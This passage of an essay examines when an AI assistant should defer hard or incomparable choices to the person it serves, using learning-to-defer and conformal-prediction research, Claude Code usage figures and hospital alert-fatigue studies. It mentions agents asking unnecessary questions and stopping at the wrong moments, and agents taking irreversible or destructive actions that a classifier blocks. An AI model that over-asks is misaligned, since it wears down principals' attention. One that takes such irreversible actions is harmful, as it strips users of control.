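Suppose the service has to judge whether a home can look after a resident with dementia. The model has a 0.6 chance of being right, a nurse has a 0.8 chance, and asking her adds 0.1 to the loss. The expected loss is 0.4 if the model answers and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 if the nurse does, so the system defers. If asking her added more than 0.2, the model would answer.

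This loss is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute. They add "defer" to the model's possible outputs. Each training case pushes up the output for the correct answer and, if the expert was also right, the output for "defer". With no penalty for asking the expert, the outputs in the dementia example would settle at 33 per cent for the likelier answer, 22 per cent for the other and 44 per cent for "defer". Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the substitute leads to the same decisions as the ideal rule, provided there is no restriction on the model.

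Training the model and the deferral rule together matters most when the model is simple. In one of the paper's examples, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If engineers train it with the rule, it can defer to the expert on the larger group and be fitted to the smaller one.

### More experts, less time and language models

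Other researchers have extended the method to several experts. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022), the ideal rule is to follow whichever of the model and the experts is most likely to be right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also covers two-stage training, in which engineers leave an existing model unchanged and train only the deferral rule. That would suit a service that rents a large language model and can't retrain it. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) describes a system that can hand over parts of an output, such as individual words, instead of all of it.

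Expert time is limited too. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed for training. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers language models whose human reviewers have a queue, so deferring is less worthwhile when the reviewers are busy.

A rule that sends each case to the person most likely to match the label can send it to the wrong person. Suppose the label is the home that a review panel later judged best. A professional adviser agrees with the panel 80 per cent of the time, and relatives 70 per cent. The rule would send the father's case to the adviser, although the daughter is the one with a claim to decide.

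The rule also assumes that an expert is equally accurate whatever mix of cases she receives. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Much of the Same* by asking 226 people to label galaxies as smooth or non-smooth in images that a system had deferred to them. People who saw mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind than people who saw an even mix. The researchers suggest that people who keep giving the same answer begin to doubt it, as students do when the answer to every exam question seems to be "B". An adviser who received mainly incomparable pairs might likewise start picking one option as better after repeatedly saying "neither", though the effect may not carry over, since the galaxy task has correct answers.

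### The label problem

Now suppose the choice is between home A and home B, and the label is the home that an earlier family booked given the same scores. That family couldn't rank the homes, so it tossed a coin. Neither the model nor the expert can predict the toss, so each matches the label half the time. The expected loss is 0.5 if the model answers and 0.5 + c if the expert does, so the system never defers if c is above zero.

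When the recorded choices are split less evenly, the expert looks less accurate than the model. If earlier families went by whichever admissible weight came to mind, 68 per cent of them booked A. A model that always predicts A matches 68 per cent of the labels, while an expert who chooses the way the families did matches only 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56 per cent. The system would therefore decide such cases itself even if there were no penalty for deferring.

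If the service instead records the expert's own answer as the label, that answer always counts as correct. Suppose the daughter is the expert and chooses by tossing a coin, with her values and the homes the same as before. The model still matches her answer only half the time, so the system defers whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.5.

Researchers often use a majority vote as the label, which gives a result in between. One dataset that Pesenti and colleagues use has three people's annotations for each tweet and treats the majority view as correct. If three people each tossed a coin to choose between homes A and B, each would match the majority 75 per cent of the time, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with her. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) uses a similar comparison in training, checking each expert's decisions against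 the experts' combined decision.

| Label recorded for A against B | Model matches | Expert matches | System defers if asking costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's coin toss | 50% | 50% | Never defers |
| Another person's momentary weighting | 68% | 56% | Never defers |
| Majority of three tosses, including the expert's | 50% | 75% | 0.25 |
| The expert's own coin toss | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
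| The expert's own habit of taking the first home listed | 100% | 100% | Never defers |

The homes are incomparable in every row. Whether the system defers depends on whose answer the service recorded and how predictable that answer was. The threshold of 0.5 would also apply if the daughter found the homes equally good, or if she had a hidden weight and the model had no information about it.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions from disagreement inherent in the task. Better instructions can fix the first kind, but the second kind may have no single correct label. The loss above counts any mismatch with the label as an error, whatever caused it.

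The loss omits the better reasons for asking the daughter, which are her right to decide and her ability to commit to a home. A defender of the method could reply that the first row is correct, because the assistant has no informational reason to ask about incomparable homes. But the other two reasons still apply there, and they aren't why the system defers in the fourth row.

### Adding "incomparable" as a label

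An obvious fix is to let people record that neither home is better and train the system to predict that answer. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) does something similar for yes-or-no decisions. Its training data include cases labelled "TBD", so the model learns when to give that answer, and it also falls back on "TBD" when its confidence is low. But "TBD" there means that the evidence is insufficient, which a label for incomparability has to exclude. Drago and colleagues did offer a label for incomparability, but to a simulated expert rather than a person.

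Dickerson and colleagues tested an explicit label for indecision on a real conflict of values, the choice of which patient should receive a kidney. They fine-tuned four open language models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who could choose a patient or flip a coin, and then tested the models on ten more decisions from each person. The most accurate model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45 to 66 per cent accuracy. But when the models predicted a coin flip, the person had chosen a patient more than 60 per cent of the time, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the coin flips people made. A system that deferred whenever it predicted a coin flip would therefore defer mostly in cases the person could decide, and would miss most of the cases the person couldn't.

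The trouble may come partly from pooling many people's data. One person can be torn between two patients when another finds the choice easy, so a model of a single principal might do better. However, Dickerson and colleagues also showed language models a few of a person's earlier answers, and this did not recover that person's preferences.

Choosing to flip a coin is also a poor sign that someone finds two options incomparable, because people sometimes do it when no values conflict. McElfresh and colleagues, who collected the data, describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose between them, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to.

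McElfresh and colleagues also fitted several explanations of indecision to each of the 106 people who used the coin flip. The explanation based on conflict was not the best fit for any of them. This is weaker evidence against conflict as an explanation than it seems, because their version of conflict works like the Pareto test, which leaves even A and the much better-run home E unranked.

The service would therefore need separate answers for "equally good", "I need more information" and "neither is better, and they aren't equal". It could check a sample of these answers by slightly improving one of the options and asking for the comparison again.

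Marking past cases "defer" would not be enough to determine the best rule, as *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves. Suppose the service marks a case when the expert was right and the model was wrong, and that a third of the cases in each of two cities have the mark. In the first city, the expert and the model were both right in all the other cases, so always deferring would cause no errors. In the second, only the model was right in the other cases, so never deferring would be better than always deferring, even though the same share of cases is marked.

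### Disagreement between models

The service could run an ensemble like Wang's before the learned rule. Pairs the ensemble flagged would go to the daughter. For the rest, the learned rule would decide whether an expert should check the facts.

Disagreement played a similar part in the original version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's comparisons. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), that version trained several models to predict people's preferences, then asked people about the comparisons on which the models' predictions differed most, to resolve the disagreement.

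When homes are incomparable, the disagreement needs to remain, so retraining on forced choices must not narrow the range of weights each family says it could accept. Wang didn't test his ensemble, so it is unclear how well this would work on real value conflicts.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

A system can also output a set of answers and ask a person whenever the set contains more than one. A statistical method called conformal prediction builds the sets so that they contain the correct answer at least as often as the designer requires. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with two bowls on the counter, should ask which one. Their method works as follows:

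1. A language model lists four possible next steps, plus "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score.
2. The researchers collect about 400 example situations, label the correct step in each and note the score the model gave it.
3. They find a cut-off that enough of the correct steps reach. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the basic formula requires 361 out of 400.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose from the set.

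Ren and colleagues report that their method reduced the help the robots needed by 10 to 24 per cent compared with other methods. The main guarantee assumes that exactly one option is correct and that the person knows which. They also provide an extension for cases with several acceptable options.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the care-home assistant scores A at 0.55 and B at 0.42. Both homes are in the set, so it asks the daughter. That seems right, but it would also ask if she had a weight that it hadn't learned. It might also score A at 0.95 and not ask, since language models tend to be decisive about value conflicts.

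The system can meet the guarantee despite this failure, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose a tenth of the service's cases involve incomparable homes labelled by coin toss, and the system always outputs a single home for them. It misses the label in half of these, or 5 per cent of all cases. If its other misses make up no more than another 5 per cent of all cases, it still meets the 90 per cent target without ever asking about an incomparable pair.

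The guarantee also depends on which labels the designer uses to set the cut-off. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) studied skin conditions that experts often diagnose differently. They set the cut-off using majority-vote labels, aiming for sets that included the right label 72 per cent of the time. Measured against the experts' own annotations, the sets fell short by 10 per cent on average. The researchers closed the gap by drawing labels at random from the spread of expert opinion.

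According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the theory behind this fix guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, where α is the error rate the designer allows. For a 72 per cent target, the guarantee is 44 per cent. The paper proposes an alternative that guarantees the full 1 − α.

Drawing labels this way would help the placement service. If 68 per cent of families book A and 32 per cent book B, random draws preserve the choices of B that a majority vote would erase. However, families may differ because each has its own complete ranking. A set containing both homes would then show that families disagree, and this daughter might still have a clear preference.

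How the person chooses from the set also matters. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), a user who finds several workable actions in the set selects the one the language model scored highest. This rule makes sense if any workable action will do, but if the daughter used it to choose a care home, she would only be repeating the assistant's own answer.

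Ren and colleagues included ambiguities about human preferences in their experiments, and Stutz and colleagues tested disputed diagnoses. Both cases differ from that of a person whose own values leave the options unranked, so these results don't show that a set would identify such a person.

### A cost for deciding without authority

The remaining repair is to put the daughter's right to decide into the loss. Mozannar and Sontag allow the cost of the model's answer to depend on the case as well as on whether the answer is wrong. A designer could therefore add a charge, a(x), whenever the system makes a decision that belongs to the principal. The system would then defer to her when

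Pr(she is right | x) − c(x) + a(x) ≥ Pr(model is right | x).

In the coin-toss case both probabilities are 0.5, so the system defers if the charge is at least as high as the cost of asking. If the charge for choosing a father's care home is 0.3 and the cost of asking is 0.1, the system would ask the daughter. The charge for choosing the traveller's hotel might be only 0.02, so the system would book one without asking. The charge should also apply when the system sends the case to a hired adviser, because the adviser has no more right to choose the father's home than the system does.

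Existing training methods could probably handle the extra term, since penalizing the system for deciding has the same effect as lowering the penalty for deferring. Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. The system can't learn it from the accuracy of its decisions, because it can overstep its authority and still be right. The designer or the principal has to set the penalty, and it should fall to zero if the daughter says, "Pick one for me."

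The charge doesn't detect incomparability either. With the same numbers, the system would also ask her to choose between A and A+, which is the same home with an extra night nurse, even though she and the model would both almost certainly choose correctly. To avoid such questions, the designer could apply the charge only when the ensemble finds a conflict.

A large enough gap in accuracy can also outweigh a finite penalty for deciding without her. If the model had a 0.95 chance of matching the label and she had a 0.5 chance, the system would decide without her. If she has said never to book without her approval, the service should enforce that with a fixed rule outside the learned system. Mozannar and Sontag's experiments involved images, offensive language and chest X-rays, so they don't show how such a penalty would work when values conflict.

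Learning to defer is better suited to the factual questions that come before the choice. If home B's care score depends on an old inspection report, a nurse may be able to tell from the report how good the care is now. The next inspection will show whether she or the model was right.

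## How often the system would stop to ask

The service could also skip the learned rule and stop to ask whenever its ensemble flags a choice as hard. Families would tolerate that only if it happened rarely. Wang doesn't estimate how often it would happen, but the frequency can be estimated with a simple model.

### Two random options

Suppose the assistant scores two options on d criteria, the scores are random and independent, and exact ties never occur. Each option then has a 2^(−d) chance of leading on every criterion. The chance that neither does is 1 − 2^(1−d), the formula used earlier for the Pareto test. This is 50 per cent for two criteria, 75 per cent for three and about 94 per cent for five.

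Longer lists make a clear winner even less likely. Suppose the assistant lists ten homes from the closest to the furthest. The closest home is always Pareto optimal. The kth home is Pareto optimal only if it offers better care than every closer home, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of Pareto optimal homes is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9.

With a third criterion, the kth home has to be Pareto optimal on the other two criteria among the first k homes, which has probability (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k. The expected number of Pareto optimal homes rises to about 5.1. One home comes first on every criterion 10 per cent of the time with two criteria and 1 per cent of the time with three, so a system that stopped to ask in all other cases would stop at almost every choice.

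### Narrower ranges of weights

Most principals would rule out extreme weights, which lowers the rate. Take two criteria, with every score from 0 to 10 equally likely, and a range of admissible weights centred on one half. Let r be the lowest weight in the range divided by the highest. The probability that two options are incomparable is

1/2 − 2r/3 + r²/6.

The 1/2 is the chance that each option leads on one criterion. The other two terms remove the pairs in which one option's lead is so much larger that the option wins at every admissible weight.

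| Admissible weights | Two homes | Ten homes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 24% | 46% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 7% | 13% |

The last column gives the chance that different homes come first at the two ends of the range. When that happens, Wang's ensemble would flag the choice. Even with a principal whose values are fairly definite, the system would ask about one in eight choices of this size.

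The assistant would make some of these stops only because it doesn't know the daughter's values precisely. If her range is 0.45 to 0.6, about 10 per cent of pairs are incomparable for her. An assistant that has narrowed her range only to 0.3 to 0.7 would ask about 24 per cent, so about three-fifths of its questions would concern pairs that her values already rank. Only those questions should become rarer as it learns more about her values.

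### Correlated criteria

Real scores are rarely independent. If well-funded homes have both better nursing and better food, one home will often score higher on both. If scores on the two criteria are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the probability that each of two options leads on one criterion is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. The table shows how correlation changes the rate for different ranges of weights.

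| Correlation | Weights 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% | 39% | 11% |
| 0 | 50% | 24% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 14% | 4% |

A care-home assistant would probably find that closeness and quality are negatively correlated. Homes that are both close and well run fill up first, so those with free places tend to be good in one respect and weak in the other. A sensible search would also discard every home that another beats on both criteria, leaving only pairs in which one home is closer and the other is better run. Weights from 0.3 to 0.7 leave about half of such pairs unranked (49 per cent in the uniform model).

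### Long tasks

An agent working on a long task makes many decisions, and small rates add up. If each decision has a probability p of being hard and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one stop in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 per cent of decisions are hard and the system stops at each of them, a task with 200 decisions has an 87 per cent chance of at least one stop, and two stops on average. To keep the chance of any stop below 5 per cent, only about one decision in 3,900 could be hard. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people said they didn't know how they ranked two gambles in about 3 per cent of their answers. At that rate, the system would stop six times on average in 200 decisions.

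Hard decisions may come in clusters, because the same conflict tends to recur within a task. Suppose the 200 decisions fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group has a 1 per cent chance of containing only hard decisions and otherwise contains none. The average is still two hard decisions per task, but only 18 per cent of tasks contain any. One answer from the principal might also settle every decision in a group.

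The weakest assumption in the model is that the options are random. An agent renaming a file or looking up a telephone number usually has one sensible thing to do. The percentages therefore apply to decisions between real alternatives, and the model can't show how much of an agent's work involves such decisions.

### What coding agents do

Coding agents provide some of the best field data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median turn, or stretch of work between one stop and the next, lasts about 45 seconds. New users interrupted Claude in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they approved all actions automatically also rose, from roughly 20 per cent to over 40 per cent. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step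 in when something goes wrong, though they may also be attempting harder tasks.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
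| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If the categories are accurate, at most 35 per cent of the stops concerned incomparable approaches. The share could be lower, because a user may easily rank two approaches once she sees them, or not care which one Claude takes. Claude classified the stops, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the sessions by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The sessions were mostly software engineering, where people can test the result, so families choosing care homes may behave differently.

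According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which ask whether Claude may run a particular command. That could be the right response, since most commands are safe. To test whether people were still reading the prompts, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

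A system that stopped at 24 per cent of 200 decisions would ask 49 questions. If attention falls as it did among the testers, the daughter would barely be reading the questions by the end. The comparison is imperfect because the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and they were judging whether a command was safe, which has a correct answer. The figures also come from a company announcing a product that replaces most of these prompts.

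Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but people probably also take more interest in a question about the direction of the work. That is some reason to think the daughter would consider one message about her father's home more carefully than the forty-ninth message about his paperwork.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Such fatigue would undermine the specific reasons for asking about incomparable options. Neither home is worse, so the daughter can't choose the worse one by tapping the first on the screen out of habit. But she would be letting the order of the list determine where her father lives, without committing to the home or exercising much judgment.

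### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have a longer record of this problem, because prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 warnings about drug interactions at one Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 92 per cent of them. In 33 per cent of overrides, doctors gave as their reason that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27 per cent that they would adjust the dose as recommended. Many doctors were apparently following the advice while dismissing the alert, though others may have picked whichever reason let them close the window fastest.

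The Saudi figure is high but not unusual. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 49 to 96 per cent across health systems, with a median of 87 per cent. It also describes a large medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 per cent fewer alerts, and staff accepted the new alerts more readily.

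Some evidence suggests that a high volume of alerts is itself harmful. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and could not establish the cause. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a finding that clinicians' acceptance falls by about 30 per cent with each additional alert during a visit. If each fall is 30 per cent of the acceptance that remains, five more alerts would leave acceptance at about 17 per cent of its starting level.

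According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians who override false alarms automatically may miss the true ones. Similarly, an assistant that asked about restaurants, taxis and hotels could get its principal into the habit of dismissing questions, including the one about the care home.

### Ways to ask less often

A designer can filter out some hard choices before they reach the principal. The next table shows the results of applying several filters to a task of 200 independent decisions, each between two random options judged on two criteria.

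| When the system stops | Share of decisions | Average stops | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each option leads on one criterion | 50% | 100 | Over 99% |
| Incomparable for weights 0.3–0.7 | 24% | 49 | Over 99% |
| The same, with at least 1 point at stake | 8% | 15 | Over 99% |
| The same, with at least 2 points at stake | 1.5% | 3 | 95% |
| Incomparable for weights 0.3–0.7, and the step is irreversible | 0.2% | 0.4 | 32% |

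In the rows with points at stake, the system stops only if each option scores at least that many points below the other under some admissible weighting. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and scores out of ten, a margin of m points multiplies the rate of stops by (1 − m/4)⁴, so a one-point margin removes about two-thirds of them.

A one-point threshold would also remove the question about homes A and B. Booking A could leave the daughter at most 0.9 points worse off, at a weight of 0.3, so the assistant would book it without asking. A point of care-home quality matters far more to her than a point of hotel quality, so the threshold has to vary with the kind of choice. The designer could set a low threshold for homes, jobs and medical treatment and a high one for hotels and restaurants, and the principal could adjust them.

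Hospitals sort alerts in a similar way. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers one hospital with three levels of prescription alert. The system intercepted 97 per cent of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54 per cent of those that triggered a warning and 1 per cent of those that triggered a reminder. Fewer than 3 per cent of the alerts were mandatory. Sorting by severity may have helped staff save their attention for serious cases. But the levels also covered different kinds of error, and a mandatory alert may be harder to dismiss even for someone who hasn't read it.

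Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that what people should delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the stakes. That is a good reason for the system not to ask about a grave decision when one option is clearly better, but it doesn't show that the system should stop to ask about every hard choice. Chang allows that saving time can be an outside reason to toss a coin, and a threshold for asking could reflect that reason.

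A threshold for single decisions can miss a pattern, though. Suppose an assistant books 50 hotels a year for a traveller and always picks the cheaper hotel when two are incomparable. No single booking justifies asking her, but she may be unhappy to learn that she has spent a year in noisy rooms. A short summary of these choices every few months would let her object.

Batching, or collecting questions and asking them together, is most useful when there are many questions. With 49 hard decisions in a task of 200, an assistant that asked after every 50 decisions would interrupt its principal four times instead of 49. If only 1 per cent of decisions were hard, the same schedule would reduce the average number of interruptions only from 2 to about 1.6, because most batches would contain one question or none. A batch of a dozen questions can also be as tiring as a dozen separate messages. Batching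 also doesn't work when a decision can't wait, for example if home B will give its place away tonight and the next batch is due on Friday.

The start of a task is often the best time to ask several questions at once, before later steps depend on the answers. The assistant could ask the daughter about distance, nursing and cost in one message, as OpenAI's model does with its assumptions about the London trip. The assistant can't foresee every conflict, so some questions would still come later.

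Standing instructions settle a class of decisions in advance. An instruction that narrowed the admissible weights from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.55 would reduce the share of incomparable pairs from 24 to 7 per cent. The daughter might also say, "If two homes are hard to separate, choose the closer one." The only question left would be whether she meant that rule to cover cases like this one.

Tired users tend to write instructions that are far too broad. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that allowed nearly as much in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. An assistant should therefore suggest narrow instructions, such as one covering hotels below a certain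 price for a single trip, and remind the principal of them before they affect anything serious.

Asking only about irreversible steps reduces the number of questions the most. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents using its models and found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The last row of the table combines that figure with the 24 per cent of pairs that are incomparable for weights from 0.3 to 0.7. Irreversibility and incomparability may not be independent, and the sample gives extra weight to long programming jobs with many small edits, so the true rate for a personal assistant could be much higher.

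Claude Code's auto mode uses a related filter. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude finds another way to proceed or asks the user. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block. The classifier stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test. It can do this because safety checks usually have a right answer, so software can do much of the checking and people can focus on choices that depend on their values.

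Irreversibility is harder to judge outside a computer. The daughter can cancel a booking at home A, but home B may have given its place to someone else by then. The assistant should count the loss of an alternative as irreversible. Early steps that are easy to undo can also settle a later choice, as when the assistant drops B from the shortlist and nobody looks at it again.

### Domains full of hard choices

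None of these measures would make asking practical in a moving car. If Wang's self-driving car chose a trajectory ten times a second and only one choice in 10,000 were hard, it would ask the person behind the wheel about every 17 minutes, and that person would often have less than a second to answer. Wang expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses, and would focus on agents that choose less often and more slowly.

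In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, Chang (2025) accepts that human involvement may make some AI systems too inefficient to be useful. She considers this appropriate because she thinks AI is less suited to a domain the more hard cases it contains. On this view, if a system constantly stopped to ask, that would be a sign that people should make the decisions in that domain.

This seems at odds with her hopes for her own project. According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, Chang believes an interactive model could be important in areas full of hard choices, such as law, health and politics. The two positions are compatible if she means that AI can point out hard choices to people in those areas but shouldn't decide alone. She is also working on an early-stage project, led by Goodman, to build algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior military commanders face in war games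 and operations. Wang's worry about military AI mainly concerns decisions made too fast for anyone to review, whereas a commander planning an operation may have hours.

Chang's view is a poor guide for driving. A driver doesn't commit ten times a second to a way of balancing a cyclist's safety against a passenger's comfort. She mostly reacts, so returning each choice to her would gain little even if she had time to answer. The stops would show that the car asks about the wrong level of decision, not that a person should be driving.

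Wang's example of liver allocation suggests that it is better to ask people to set a general rule than to decide each case. Policymakers make the hard choice when they set the rule's parameters, and the rule then ranks the patients automatically whenever a liver becomes available. A regulator could similarly decide how much extra room cars must give cyclists, and passengers could choose a gentler or faster ride within that limit.

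The number of hard choices in a domain therefore matters less than how many of them one decision can settle. A single rule can cover millions of similar driving manoeuvres. Families differ much more, and a rule that suits one father may be wrong for another, which makes Chang's conclusion more convincing for care homes than for cars. But a family chooses a care home perhaps once or twice, so being asked each time would not be much of a burden.

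## What to do when no human can answer in time

Even a single question is useless if the daughter is on a plane when the assistant needs her answer. Suppose the homes will offer their places to other families at six this evening, and she lands at nine. The assistant needs a fallback rule for what to do with incomparable options when no human can answer in time.

Another home, G, has a free place. It scores (5, 6), a compromise between A (8, 4) and B (4, 7). The table shows each home's worst score and greatest regret across the admissible weightings. Regret is how many points a home scores below the best available one at a given weighting.

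| Home | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | Worst score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| G | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

G beats A at weights below 0.4 and B at weights above 0.5. Neither A nor B beats G on every admissible weighting, so all three homes are maximal. Here is what the assistant would do under eight possible fallback rules.

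| Fallback rule | What the assistant books |
|---|---|
| Pick at random among the maximal options | A, B or G, with equal chances |
| Keep the status quo | Nothing, because the father has no place yet |
| Take the most reversible option | Whichever home is easiest to cancel |
| Use the midpoint of the weights | A |
| Maximise the worst score | G |
| Minimise the greatest regret | A |
| Follow a default the principal set in advance | A, if she said "the closer one" |
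| Act, then seek ratification | Any of the three, for her to approve or cancel later |

The last rule must be combined with one of the others, because the assistant has to book something before the daughter can approve it. The two cautious rules lead to different bookings. The assistant books G if it is guarding against a low score and A if it is guarding against missing a much better home.

### A compromise that is never the best home

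At every admissible weight, A or B scores higher than G. Like the middling home D, G is maximal but fails Broome's stricter test, which requires an option to come first or tie for first on some admissible weighting. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) names Peter Walley as an advocate of maximality and Isaac Levi as an advocate of the stricter test, often called E-admissibility. Both wrote about sets of probabilities, but the same tests work for sets of weights.

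The daughter may never decide how much weight to give closeness and care, and someone torn between them could reasonably want a home that is decent at both. The stricter test is still appealing because, whatever weights she chose, she would wish the assistant had booked a different home.

Suppose the assistant rolls a die and books A on a 1 or 2 and B otherwise. The average closeness is then 5.33, compared with 5 for G, and the average care score is 6, the same as G's. The roll's expected score is higher than G's at every admissible weight, by 0.1 to 0.23 points, so G is no longer maximal. This is an instance of a general result in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018), that the two tests coincide once the chooser may randomise.

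Still, the father will live in A or B, not in an average of the two, and neither is better than G. It is odd that a gamble between A and B could be better than G when the assistant knows that the home the gamble selects won't be better.

### Hare's dollar and Schoenfield's traveller

This oddity is closely related to a puzzle in Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). You have no preference between two items, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't change that. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes into which of two opaque boxes, then puts a dollar in the right-hand box while you watch. Must you take the right-hand box?

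In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield set out Hare's arguments on both sides. The dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and you know of no reason to take the other. Hare also compares the puzzle with a game that has the same chances of each outcome but only one box, which you can take with or without a dollar. In that game, you should obviously take the dollar. On the other side, you would have no preference between the two boxes if you could see into them, and it seems reasonable to follow your better-informed self.

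Hare leans towards the view that you must take the dollar. His theory, prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent way of completing your preferences. This rule is much the same as E-admissibility.

Schoenfield (2014) defends the opposite answer in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*. In the paper's example, you want to give money either to a programme that would serve homeless people an extra 50 meals a day or to a new arts programme in a low-income school, and the two are on a par. You have to deliver the cash in person. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you can't remember which is which or look it up. You then notice a man with a heavy suitcase walking east, and you could give him a lift.

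However you value the programmes, going east has the higher expected value, because it offers the same chances plus the lift. But you also know that going east will not turn out better than going west, because wherever the offices are, a lift is too small an improvement to put one programme ahead of the other.

Schoenfield proposes a constraint, called LINK, that she thinks any decision theory for parity must satisfy when only value is at stake:

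- if you are rationally certain that one option will bring about more value than the other, you must choose it;
- if you are rationally certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, you are not required to choose either.

LINK therefore permits you to go west. It conflicts with any theory that requires you to choose an option whenever every value function gives it the higher expected value, and Schoenfield says that all the theories endorsed in the literature had this requirement. She defends LINK by arguing that expected value matters only as a guide to value, and that requiring you to go east would mean requiring something you know will bring no improvement.

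In the care-home case, LINK permits the assistant to book G, because it is certain that neither A nor B is better. An assistant that followed its weightings whenever they agreed would have to prefer rolling the die.

Bales and colleagues also disagree with Hare. They hold that an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. They reply to his argument about reasons with another pair of boxes. In their example, your house has burned down, and a charity tosses a coin to decide which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both boxes.

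| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Suit shop voucher, suit and dollar | Casual shop voucher and dollar |
| Left-hand box | Casual shop voucher and suit | Suit shop voucher |

You would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than anything else, so you should take the left-hand box. But if you count the vouchers, the suit and the dollar as separate reasons, each box offers the same chances of a voucher and a suit, and only the right-hand box has a dollar. Bales and colleagues conclude that you can't always add up reasons this way.

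Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend Hare in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They first argue against the idea that you may follow your better-informed self. Suppose one gamble gives you an improved item if a coin lands heads and the ordinary item if it lands tails, and another gamble does the reverse. You should be indifferent between the gambles before you know how the coin landed, even though you won't be once you know.

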